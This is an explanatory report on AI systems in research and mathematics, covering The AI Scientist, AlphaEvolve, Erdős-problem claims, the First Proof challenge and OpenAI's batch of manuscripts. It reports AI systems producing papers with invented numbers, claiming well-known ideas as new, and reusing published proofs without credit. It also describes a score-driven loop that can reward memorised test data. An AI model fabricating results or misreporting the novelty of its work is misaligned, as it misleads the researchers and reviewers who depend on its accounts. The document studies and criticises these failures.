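| GNoME | No | Partly | No | Main | Over four months |
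| A-Lab | Main | Main | No | No | Days, with a full reanalysis in six weeks |
| Co-scientist | No | Main, in part | Partly | No | About a month |
| Robin | No | Partly | Partly | Main | Limits visible in the announcement |
| ART | No | Disputed | Disputed | Main | Days |

Claims were most often cut back because people already knew some or all of the result. This applies at least partly to four of the five claims, and also to ART if Mestre is right. GNoME is included because Leeman and colleagues looked at a small fraction of its predictions and noticed the same problem with disorder. The next most common reason was that the result was less important than claimed, which was the main revision in three cases. Only A-Lab's results were largely wrong.

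This order makes sense, because each system had some check on whether its answer was right, even if A-Lab's was poor. Checking whether anybody already knows the answer is harder, because papers use different names for the same thing and a search can't find unpublished results. The people most likely to recognise an old result are the few who work on that exact problem, and they usually hear about a claim only when it is announced.

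We can't estimate from five famous cases how often such claims fail in general, because critics spend their time on the announcements that attract attention. But the cases give some idea of how long to wait before judging a claim. Where the group had published its data, as at A-Lab, a few specialists with the right software found most of the problems in about six weeks. It will take experiments to find out what ART does, and we may not learn where Claude got the idea unless Anthropic releases the logs.

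## Can an AI system carry a research project from idea to paper?

Co-scientist and Robin proposed ideas, and people did the laboratory work. In machine learning, an experiment is usually a program that a computer can run unaided, so a whole project is easier to automate than in most other sciences. The best-known attempt is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and several university partners. The first version appeared in 2024 and the second in April 2025, and Nature published a paper on both in March 2026.

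The system writes complete papers, and one of them scored well enough to get into a workshop at a leading conference. But people had picked that paper from a larger set, and its main experiment had a serious flaw. Outside tests of the first version found unoriginal ideas and made-up numbers. Later versions need less preparation, but there is much less evidence that their results are more trustworthy.

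### From a topic to a finished paper

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe two variants. The template-based one starts from a working program that people supply, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The template-free one writes its own program. Both use existing language models for every step:

1. The system builds up a list of ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and a plan for experiments.
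2. It searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, and discards ideas that look too much like published work.
3. It writes or modifies code, runs the experiments and takes notes on the results.
4. It fills in a blank conference paper section by section, then searches for papers to cite.
5. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a verdict.

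The variants differ most in step 3. The template-based system runs up to five experiments in a row and tries up to four times to repair each one that crashes. The template-free system tries several versions of its program in parallel, sets aside any that crash or produce unclear graphs, and has a language model choose the most promising of the rest. It works in four stages: getting something to work, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. A whole project takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

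The table shows what people contributed.

| Stage | Template-based version | Template-free version, for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A research goal and some starting ideas | The workshop's theme, then a request for more practical ideas |
| Choice of ideas | Optional | Three chosen from about forty |
| Novelty search | Access to Semantic Scholar | Access to Semantic Scholar |
| Code | A working experiment and a program to plot its results | None |
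| Writing | A blank paper in the right format | A blank paper, instructions and a page limit |
| Choice of papers | Optional | The best paper for each idea, after people had checked the code |

The developers use the Automated Reviewer's scores to measure progress. Lu and colleagues report that its decisions match conference decisions about as well as human reviewers' decisions match each other. To measure this, they average the share of accepted papers that it accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. For papers from 2025 the average was 66 per cent, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference.

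But the Automated Reviewer and people tended to make opposite errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for people, who more often rejected papers that other reviewers had accepted. This leniency makes the Automated Reviewer a poor safeguard against weak papers from a system that can produce them cheaply.

### One acceptance out of three

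The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was part of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and focused on deep learning ideas that had unexpectedly failed. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers there and nowhere else. The reviewers assessed 43 papers in all and knew that some came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it above the acceptance threshold and in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

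Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI Scientist-v2* how the team chose the three papers it submitted. The system first produced about twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, then about twenty more after the team changed the prompt to ask for applications in fields such as finance and agriculture. People picked three of these ideas. The system ran each one several times, and people read the resulting papers and submitted the best one for each idea. The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* reported that people only provided the topic and selected the papers, which leaves out their choice of ideas.

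Nobody edited the code, results or text, so Yamada and colleagues argue that choosing among the outputs was not intervention in the science. They compare it to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They are right that the system wrote the paper by itself. But they do not say how many finished papers the three were chosen from, so readers can't calculate a success rate. They say they wanted to know whether at least one paper could pass, not how often papers would.

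Even the one-in-three acceptance rate is a poor measure of the system's reliability. The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. If each of the system's papers had only a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one got in would still have been about two in three. People had also judged these three papers to be the system's best before submitting them.

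The successful paper was about helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. It tested a penalty for large changes in how the network represents successive symbols. The penalty did not help on made-up arithmetic expressions, and sometimes it made the results worse. The reviewers liked the clear negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked.

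When the developers examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57 per cent between the training and test data. A network can remember expressions it saw in training, so this overlap could hide any benefit from the penalty. This is a particular danger at a workshop for negative results, because a faulty experiment can produce the same disappointing graph as a bad idea. The paper's interpretations of two of its own figures were also wrong.

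Reviewers miss errors in human papers too, so the acceptance still shows that the system can turn a broad theme into a short, coherent paper that specialists find interesting. But the reviewers judged the write-up without rerunning the experiment, so their approval doesn't show that the finding is true. The standard for acceptance was also fairly low. The main ICLR conference accepted 32 per cent of submissions that year, and the developers concluded that none of their three papers was good enough for it.

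The Nature paper describes the same three submissions, so it adds no new verdict from human reviewers. It does add the test of the Automated Reviewer and some evidence that papers score higher with newer models and more computing time. In July 2026, Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) described the result as "a fully AI-authored paper clearing formal academic scrutiny". That is accurate only if "formal academic scrutiny" means the first round of review at a workshop.

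### An outside test of the first version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tried the template-based version on a topic they chose themselves, reducing the energy use of recommendation software. A third-year computer science student spent about 15 hours writing the starting program, though the researchers had expected a prompt to be enough. They also had to supply two seed ideas, and the system added ten.

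| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Novelty search | It labelled all 12 ideas new, including several well-known ones |
| Experiments | 5 of the 12 failed because of coding errors |
| Papers | 4 of the 7 contained wrong or invented numbers |
| Citations | The median paper had five; only 5 of all 34 dated from 2020 or later |
| Automated review | It recommended rejecting all 7 papers but missed their worst faults |

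The seed ideas tested the novelty search well because the researchers knew that neither was new. One was "e-fold cross-validation", a way of testing a model with fewer repetitions. Papers using that exact name were available on Semantic Scholar, but the system did not cite them. The system's experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one each time. The system also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, so e-fold cross-validation appeared to give better results, which the method's design makes impossible.

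Another paper claimed to have saved energy because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although the program used more memory. One paper still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

They were nevertheless impressed by how little money and time the papers took. The seven papers cost $42 in model fees and required about 25 hours of human work, not counting installation, or roughly $6 and three and a half hours each. They estimate that a student would need 20 to 40 hours for a similar paper. The comparison slightly favors the machine because it omits the time someone would need to find the wrong numbers before using any of the papers.

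The study was small, with one topic, one dataset and one starting program, and it used a language model from May 2024. A more experienced user might have supplied a better program, but the choice of program would not explain the invented numbers or the failure to find papers on e-fold cross-validation.

### How many of the ideas were copies?

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked harder for copied ideas. Thirteen experts examined 50 AI-written research documents: 36 new proposals, four that an earlier study had published as examples, and ten of The AI Scientist's showcase papers. The researchers told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source, then asked each suspected source's authors whether they agreed.

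For 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent), the source's authors confirmed that the method either directly matched their earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit. The figure rises to 36 per cent when cases where the authors could not be reached are included. Three of The AI Scientist's ten papers were among the confirmed cases.

One of the four example proposals described a "resonance graph" for measuring how sure a language model is of its answers. It matched a 2023 paper step by step, except that the paper called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". The experts in the earlier study, who judged AI proposals to be more novel than human ones, did not notice this match, but they were rating novelty rather than looking for a source.

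The experts had a reason to find copies, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. The published figures account for that. A more important limitation is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way. Many human papers also borrow heavily, so the study shows that copying was common, but not that machines copy more than people do. As with Anthropic's enzyme system, a match also can't show whether the model had memorized the source.

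Automatic checks for copying did badly, mainly because they failed to find the source. Gupta and Pruthi had a model write disguised versions of 480 papers. Two language models recognised about 89 per cent of the copies when shown each one with its original. When they had to find the original through Semantic Scholar, one caught 51 per cent and the other 69 per cent. This helps explain how The AI Scientist could label a well-known method as new.

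Later work suggests that the comparing step has improved but now has the opposite fault. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven novelty checks using a more recent model. They made 380 disguised proposals from 95 recent papers and, for each proposal, gave the checks a small pool of papers that included the original. The check from the first AI Scientist rejected all 380 proposals, and the check from the second version rejected 362.

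They also tested the checks on 400 ideas that were not in the pool and that researchers later published, at least in part. The first version's check rejected 52 per cent of these and the second version's rejected 39 per cent. Many of the rejected ideas presumably shared a topic or a component with earlier work, as most good research does. Liu and colleagues' own check, which compares each claim in a proposal separately, caught 97 per cent of the copies and rejected only 1.5 per cent of the new ideas.

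These figures don't measure how well the checks would search the whole literature, because the original was already in the pool. The second version also has no final yes-or-no verdict on novelty, so Liu and colleagues had to add one.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent Chinese model, with 1,136 human papers from 2026 on automated research. The human papers repeated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than the AI proposals did. Some of that is groups continuing their own projects, which is normal and often useful. The result shows that machines aren't alone in recycling methods, but it uses a different measure from Gupta and Pruthi's, so the two studies can't show whether newer systems copy less. A more informative test would have experts look for the sources of new AI and human proposals without being told which were which.

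### When does a loop count as discovery?

In the August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues asked what outsiders can check about AI systems that carry out research. They classified 24 runnable systems, most of them built for AI research. To assess autonomy, they considered who chooses the problem, who judges the results, whether the system runs experiments without approval, whether it revises its ideas, and whether it leaves a record.

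These answers give six levels. At level 2 a system completes one stage of research by itself, at level 3 it chains several stages together, and at level 4 it runs in a closed loop. Level 5, open-ended research, is an aspiration. Both versions of The AI Scientist are at level 4 on this scale, but *AutoResearch AI* puts them at level 2 on its own 0-to-4 scale because people still have to decide whether the results are valid. The two surveys largely agree about what the system does but disagree about whether an unchecked loop deserves a high level.

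Ding and colleagues deal with this by dividing level 4 into two kinds of loop. In a mechanical loop, what happens next depends on the system's own score. In an externally validated loop, whether the hypothesis is revised depends on something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker.

Suppose an AI system is trying to improve a program that recognises birds. It keeps each change that raises the program's score on a set of test photographs. If some of those photographs are also in the training data, the system can spend weeks keeping changes that only help the program remember them. The score rises, but the program may be no better at recognising birds. Testing it on new photographs from someone else would reveal the problem.

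Nine of the 24 systems reached level 4. Seven of these had mechanical loops, and an eighth claimed a loop without enough evidence to assess it. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020, had an externally validated loop. It used physical measurements to choose its next experiment and did not use a language model. ChatBattery's final candidate was made in a laboratory, but this did not count as external validation because the laboratory result did not guide the search.

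These systems had not shown, by an external standard, that their seven mechanical loops led to better science. The loops may still have improved something, since a program's score can be a good guide when the test is sound. The survey also concentrates on computational research, so it did not code Robin, whose second set of drugs followed tests on real cells.

The survey found that 20 of the 24 systems came with code, but only nine came with the random seeds or records that would help someone reproduce a run. Only nine reported any check of novelty. Some of the other 15 may have checked without reporting it, and a reported check may be poor, as the test by Beel and colleagues showed.

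The figures for published code and records are more reliable than those for novelty checks and autonomy. When a second person coded ten of the systems, the two coders agreed 90 per cent of the time on what developers had released, but only 60 per cent on novelty checks and 50 per cent on the level of autonomy. The second coder had read only the abstracts, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Still, small differences in the level of autonomy are not very reliable.

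### Are early flaws a poor guide to later versions?

Lu and colleagues argue that in machine learning, a method that barely works often becomes very good within a few years, as models, computing power and techniques improve. They also cite research finding that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. On this view, judging The AI Scientist by its crashes and blank conclusions in 2024 was a mistake. Even Beel and colleagues, who found those faults, considered them technical hurdles and expected later systems to overcome them.

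Comparing the two versions supports part of this argument.

| Weakness of the first version | Second version |
|---|---|
| People had to write a program for each new topic | Fixed |
| It followed one line of experiments and often gave up too early | Improved by trying several lines in parallel |
| It could not look at its own graphs | Improved, but the workshop paper still misread two |
| It cited the wrong papers | Still happened |
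| Its experiments did not always test what they claimed to | Still happened, as with the overlapping data |

Removing the starting program was a real gain in autonomy, and it took less than a year. Most of the remaining faults are in judging whether a result is right.

The developers' main evidence for steady improvement is a graph of paper scores against the release dates of the language models, from GPT-4 to models of mid-2025. Newer models clearly did better, though release date explains only about half the variation and each point is based on just three or six papers. The scores also come from the Automated Reviewer, so a model that learned to write more convincingly could score higher without doing better experiments. Human reviewers could tell better writing from better experiments, but the developers never submitted the first version's papers for peer review, so there are no earlier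 human reviews to compare with the workshop's.

There is better evidence that long experiments have become easier to run. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a general-purpose coding agent ran experiments on several machines for over 20 hours without human intervention. The 5 failures in 12 that Beel and colleagues recorded are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do. But Zimmer and colleagues still rely on the researcher to verify results and confirm that they are new. They wanted to keep a person in charge, so their experience doesn't prove that one is necessary, but they report that verification is only partly solved.

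Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some weaknesses, such as confident false statements, have been surprisingly hard to remove, and that it is unclear whether AI can make great conceptual leaps. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, is more optimistic. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he imagines communities of AI agents, each building on earlier discoveries. Such a community would need much better checking than The AI Scientist has had, because a fault like the overlapping data could carry over into every later paper.

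The test by Beel and colleagues would be worth repeating with a current model, since their code is public and the model fees were $42. Fewer crashes are to be expected, so it would be more informative to check whether the system recognised that two of the seed ideas were old and noticed when an experiment had not tested its hypothesis.

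## How did AI claims in mathematics go from errors to proofs of open problems?

The AI Scientist often failed to notice that a result was wrong or had already been published. Wrong results are easier to catch in mathematics, because a careful reader can point to the gap in a flawed proof. Already published results are no easier to catch, and they caused most of the embarrassment in 2025. That October, OpenAI staff announced solutions to ten open problems, but all of the solutions were already in the literature. Seven months later, another OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, and the mathematician who had exposed the earlier mistake was among those who praised the result.

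### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and selection. A person supplies a rough program and decides what counts as better by providing a function that scores the program's output. Language models propose changes to the code, the function scores each new version, and the better versions go into a pool that the models draw on for their next attempts (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

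AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of 16 numbers) with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found the 48-multiplication method. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that writing this program took 15 successive changes to the starting code. Novikov and colleagues called the result "the first improvement, after 56 years" on Strassen's method in this setting.

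Nobody disputed that the method worked, because anyone can multiply out the formulas and compare the answer with the textbook one. The dispute was about novelty. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the algebra program Maple, pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had needed only 48 multiplications in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, and that Waksman had needed only 46 in 1970. Winograd's trick was this identity:

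a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right-hand side takes less work than it appears to, because a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix and b₁b₂ only the second, so each can be calculated once and reused for several entries of the answer.

Multiplying out the brackets gives b₂a₂, while the left-hand side has a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but not for matrices, where the order of multiplication matters. Winograd's method therefore fails if the entries are themselves blocks of numbers, and fast methods save time on large matrices by working with blocks. AlphaEvolve's method does work on blocks, and the saving grows with each layer of blocks. For a 16 × 16 matrix, applying it twice takes 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications, against 2,401 for Strassen's. The old results don't refute AlphaEvolve's because they solve an easier problem.

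Igor Kaporin published a result closer to AlphaEvolve's in November 2024, six months before DeepMind's announcement. His method also used 48 multiplications, and both methods used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) mentions Kaporin's method in a footnote and reports that later work showed it cannot be rewritten without complex numbers. The same three researchers had already rewritten AlphaEvolve's method without them in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), about a month after the announcement. So AlphaEvolve's method is different from Kaporin's and more useful, but the claim that it was the first after 56 years looks wrong.

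The result was also less important than the headlines suggested. Davis (2025) objected in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, which could wipe out the saving for real matrices. That objection doesn't apply to the rewritten version. But the original method also needed 1,264 additions before any simplification, compared with 318 for Strassen's. For extremely large matrices, theorists already had methods whose number of operations grows much more slowly, though these are useless in practice.

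Davis's complaint about missing information has held up better. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent, but DeepMind published only the problems with improvements. Davis asked for the other problems, and for how much human time and how many failed settings lay behind each success. Without this information, a mathematician with a new problem can't tell whether AlphaEvolve is likely to help.

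### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, some with small cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. AI companies like this list because the problems are short and solving one attracts press coverage.

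In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, made a similar announcement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post, and Bubeck explained that he had meant solutions in the literature.

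The search was useful but badly described. Old papers often state a result in different words from the problem it solves, and finding ten such papers would have taken a person a long time. The solutions were correct, since mathematicians had written and published them. The mistake in the announcement was taking a solution's absence from one person's list as evidence that nobody knew the answer. A-Lab had made much the same mistake with its database of known crystals.

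### Aletheia's 700 problems

Two months later, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the system that would later calculate the eigenweights, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website still marked as open. This time the researchers checked for old solutions before announcing anything. Feng and colleagues report how many answers remained after each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
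| Answers that Aletheia's internal checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Counted as new and autonomous | 4 |

More than two thirds of the 200 answers were fundamentally flawed even though Aletheia's checker had passed them, so the researchers still needed people to find the good ones. Another 50 were correct only because of how the problems were worded. For example, a problem might be trivial because it left out a condition that any mathematician would take for granted.

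Nine of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. One of the nine solved a problem that Erdős posed in 1980 and that closely matched a question from a 2012 exam used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a problem can evidently stay open for decades because nobody has looked at it properly.

The remaining four count as autonomous solutions, about 0.6 per cent of the problems attempted. Three of them, including the one that Feng and colleagues also list as a rediscovery, have the lowest rating on their scale. The fourth, problem 1051, is rated a minor novelty, and Aletheia's work on it led to a research paper with a more general result. Feng and colleagues describe most of the solved problems as quite elementary and claim no major advance. The numbers from each stage are more useful to a forecaster than the four successes.

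In early 2026, people began to get around the unreliable checker by using Lean. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, together produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 728. Because the proof was in Lean, no team of graders had to check its logic. A mathematician, Sothanaphan, then rewrote it as an ordinary, readable argument.

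### First Proof

Both of these efforts used public problems, so a solution might already have existed in a forgotten paper or in a model's training data. To avoid this, a group of mathematicians created a project called First Proof. They challenged AI systems to prove results that they had proved in their own research but had not yet released. Every success would still be a rediscovery, but the model could not have copied it from a published answer.

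They held the first round in February 2026, with ten problems and a week to solve them. Anybody could take part, with any model.

| Round one | Problems apparently solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Public models, in the organisers' own tests | 2 |
| Public models, including the outside teams' efforts | 3 |
| OpenAI's internal model | 5 |
| Google's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed |
| All systems together | About 8 |

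These scores come from Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, and they are approximate because nobody formally graded the answers. The companies' systems did much better than the public ones, and the organisers could not tell why. The companies might have had better unreleased models, better software around them, or undisclosed mathematical help from their staff. Nobody has shown that staff gave such help, and Google stated that there had been "absolutely no human intervention", but entrants ran their own tests, so outsiders had to rely on their accounts.

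The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). An entry had to be a publicly available model, or published code that called one. The organisers copied each system to a fresh machine they controlled, gave it ten new problems, and allowed it 24 hours with no further contact. About 30 experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

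OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three university teams entered systems built on public models. Together they submitted 39 solutions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor corrections. Two more received an answer that people might be able to repair with a lot of work. No system made real progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry.

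The score of seven out of ten counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it, so someone with only one of those systems should expect fewer. But the problems were probably harder than a random sample from the mathematicians' work. In earlier tests with a 30-minute limit, several leading models had solved none of the final ten.

Public systems had gone from three problems to seven in about four months, though this is a rough measure of progress because the two sets of problems differed. By June, public systems under supervision could do about as well as the companies' systems had done in February. This makes undisclosed help less necessary to explain round one. The simplest explanation for the earlier gap is that the companies had better models a few months before everyone else.

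The referees' comments were more mixed than the score. One system impressed them by solving a problem about random processes in a new way. But the answers often covered routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest step, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the result. Three systems solved the second problem, all by adapting a proof of a similar result that its author had already published. Several solutions borrowed that paper's terminology, and even its labels, without citing it. The referees would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human submission.

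First Proof measures only part of what mathematicians do. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, and say they have no concrete proposal for testing AI's ability to find them.

### The unit-distance conjecture

OpenAI announced a much more important result in May 2026, shortly before the second round. It concerned a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet.

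A row of n points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs at that distance. In a square grid, most points have four neighbours one unit away, and each pair involves two points, so a large grid gives nearly 2n pairs. A finer grid, in which one unit covers several steps, can give more. If a unit is five steps, a point well inside the grid has 12 partners one unit away: four along the rows and columns, and eight on diagonals because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6n pairs in a large grid. If a unit is 65 steps, such a point has 36 partners, and a large enough grid has about 18n pairs.

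The number of pairs per point can grow without limit in this way, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed ε above zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. To disprove this, someone had to find one value of ε and larger and larger arrangements that exceeded that limit. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof and later raised the prize to $500.

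OpenAI's model found such arrangements. According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*, it used a well-known but difficult technique from algebraic number theory, although the question is about geometry.

This time outside mathematicians examined the argument and supported the claim. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who called the proof a "spectacular solution", and Bloom, who wrote that AI was helping people explore "the cathedral of mathematics". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard helped prepare a version for human readers. Jacob Tsimerman said he would have accepted the result for any journal "without hesitation", though a sceptic might discount his opinion because he announced in July that he would join OpenAI. Bloom's opinion is harder to discount, because he had good reason to be suspicious of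 another Erdős claim from OpenAI and knew better than almost anyone how to check one.

The claim of novelty is also much safer than those of 2025, because specialists had worked on this famous problem for decades and would almost certainly have known of a published solution. If Tsimerman's judgment is right, the result belongs at level 3 or above on Feng and colleagues' scale, a level that none of Aletheia's results had reached.

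The model's autonomy is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from the company. Bubeck told Johnson that a general model, not specially adapted to mathematics, had found the solution without human input. That is plausible, because similar systems worked alone under supervision in First Proof. But people chose the problem, and we cannot infer from one success how many other famous conjectures the model had failed on.

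### A verdict that lasted about a month

In April 2026, the physicists and mathematicians Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that there was "no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own", except for programs that search a predetermined space, such as AlphaEvolve. The unit-distance result came out in May. By August, *AI Finds A Way* stated as fact that AI had solved some important open problems autonomously.

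The April statement was reasonable at the time. Aletheia had already calculated the eigenweights, but few people outside that field could judge how much the result mattered, and the statement described what mathematicians generally accepted. It also anticipated that view to change, and said that AI would have to start making its own discoveries soon if the optimists were right.

Their essay also sets a more demanding standard, listing ten criteria for an autonomous discoverer. It should propose its own theorems and definitions, select the few interesting ones and explain why, and keep making discoveries for as long as it runs. The unit-distance model did not have to do any of this, because Erdős had supplied the question and 80 years of failed attempts had shown that it was worth answering. AI therefore made their verdict on discovery out of date within weeks, while most of their criteria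 remained unmet. Such a list is more useful to a forecaster than a statement that something has not happened yet, because people can still check progress against it once the statement is no longer true.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

After May the results came faster. In July, the start-up founder Dmitry Rybin asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a conjecture about flows through networks, and told it to keep going each time it failed. It produced a counterexample, which Rybin checked and posted. In August, OpenAI released ten notable results.

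On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts at once, all by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This is the denominator that DeepMind had not fully supplied for AlphaEvolve, and it allows a simple calculation:

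372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3 per cent

OpenAI thought the model's output was worth posting for about one problem in eleven. The rate of full solutions is lower, because the 372 include partial progress. If half of them were full solutions, the model solved under 5 per cent of the problems. The one-in-eleven figure also depends on how people chose the 4,000 problems. A list of neglected questions would give a higher rate than a list of famous ones, and a mathematician could infer little from either rate about a different kind of problem. Most problems got only one prompt, so more attempts would probably have raised the figure.

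OpenAI's figure is not directly comparable with Aletheia's 0.6 per cent, so the two do not show that AI became sixteen times better in ten months. Aletheia's figure counts only answers that remained after a search for earlier solutions, while OpenAI's counts any progress, on a different set of problems. A fair comparison would run both models on the same problems and apply the same tests to their answers. Some of the improvement is certainly real, as the unit-distance result shows.

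According to the same Retraction Watch report, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. That 0.4 per cent includes only errors found in one day, which is too little time to referee the whole set. If one expert refereed a manuscript a day, which is optimistic, refereeing them all would take almost two years without a day off.

Proofs written in code that a computer can check reduce that burden. The Xena Project (November 2026), which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 per cent of the papers, roughly 325, came with such code. About 400 depended on human readers. The success rate may already be out of date. Later in October OpenAI released a proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, which Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) accepted in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence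 of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The Riemann hypothesis, still open in August, was proved with AI in November, and Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem in December.

### What a checked proof leaves open

If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the statement is true, however untrustworthy the system that wrote the proof. Errors became less of an obstacle during 2026 because a model could make many mistakes on the way to a proof and Lean would reject them all.

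Someone still has to check that the statement means what it should. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In Lean, the researcher mistakenly writes that beyond any number there is a p for which p *or* p + 2 is prime, instead of p *and* p + 2. The faulty version is easy to prove because it follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which the ancient Greeks knew. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless researcher would announce a solution to the twin prime conjecture. The 50 answers from Aletheia that exploited the wording of a problem show that this is a practical danger.

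A proof checker tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new, which depends on the existing literature. It would have accepted correct proofs of all ten problems from October 2025 and of the one from the Chinese exam. It would also accept the solutions to First Proof's second problem that copied an earlier argument without credit.

Automated checking doesn't show whether a result is important either. Ding and colleagues discuss programs that generate conjectures about graphs and test them against a table of examples. The testing is easy to automate, but people still have to decide which conjectures are interesting, and studies have found that machine assessments of this differ from human ones. Often people see the value of a result only when they read it. *AI Finds A Way* gives the example of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, which wrote a program that constructed a good solution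 to a problem in combinatorics. When the researchers read the code, they noticed that it treated positions identically if they had the same remainder after division by four, which revealed a symmetry in the problem that an automated check of the construction's validity would not have shown.

This is why mathematicians complain about proofs that are correct but hard to follow. Wood told The Washington Post that the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and the hard parts only briefly, and First Proof's referees found the same. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said that a proof nobody understands does not become part of the literature. If she is right, the number of checked proofs will overstate how much mathematics is advancing, at least until people or better models have worked through the proofs.

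A proof also doesn't show who found it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced one result in a post of 24,000 characters, all plus or minus signs. They described perpendicular directions to corners of a 668-dimensional cube, a construction that mathematicians had believed possible but had never produced. A short program can confirm that the directions are perpendicular. But Alpöge had worked with Claude, and checking the signs doesn't show whether he or Claude had the idea. To find out, outsiders need the full record of prompts and failed attempts, or need to run the system themselves, as First Proof did.

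## How is credit split between people and machines?

The 668-dimensional construction raised the question of whether Levent Alpöge or Claude had the idea. Similar questions about credit have come up with far more important results, and institutions have answered them in quite different ways. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to people who built an AI system. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten proofs and argued that it would be wrong to call a person their author. In December Anthropic posted a mathematics paper signed by Claude.

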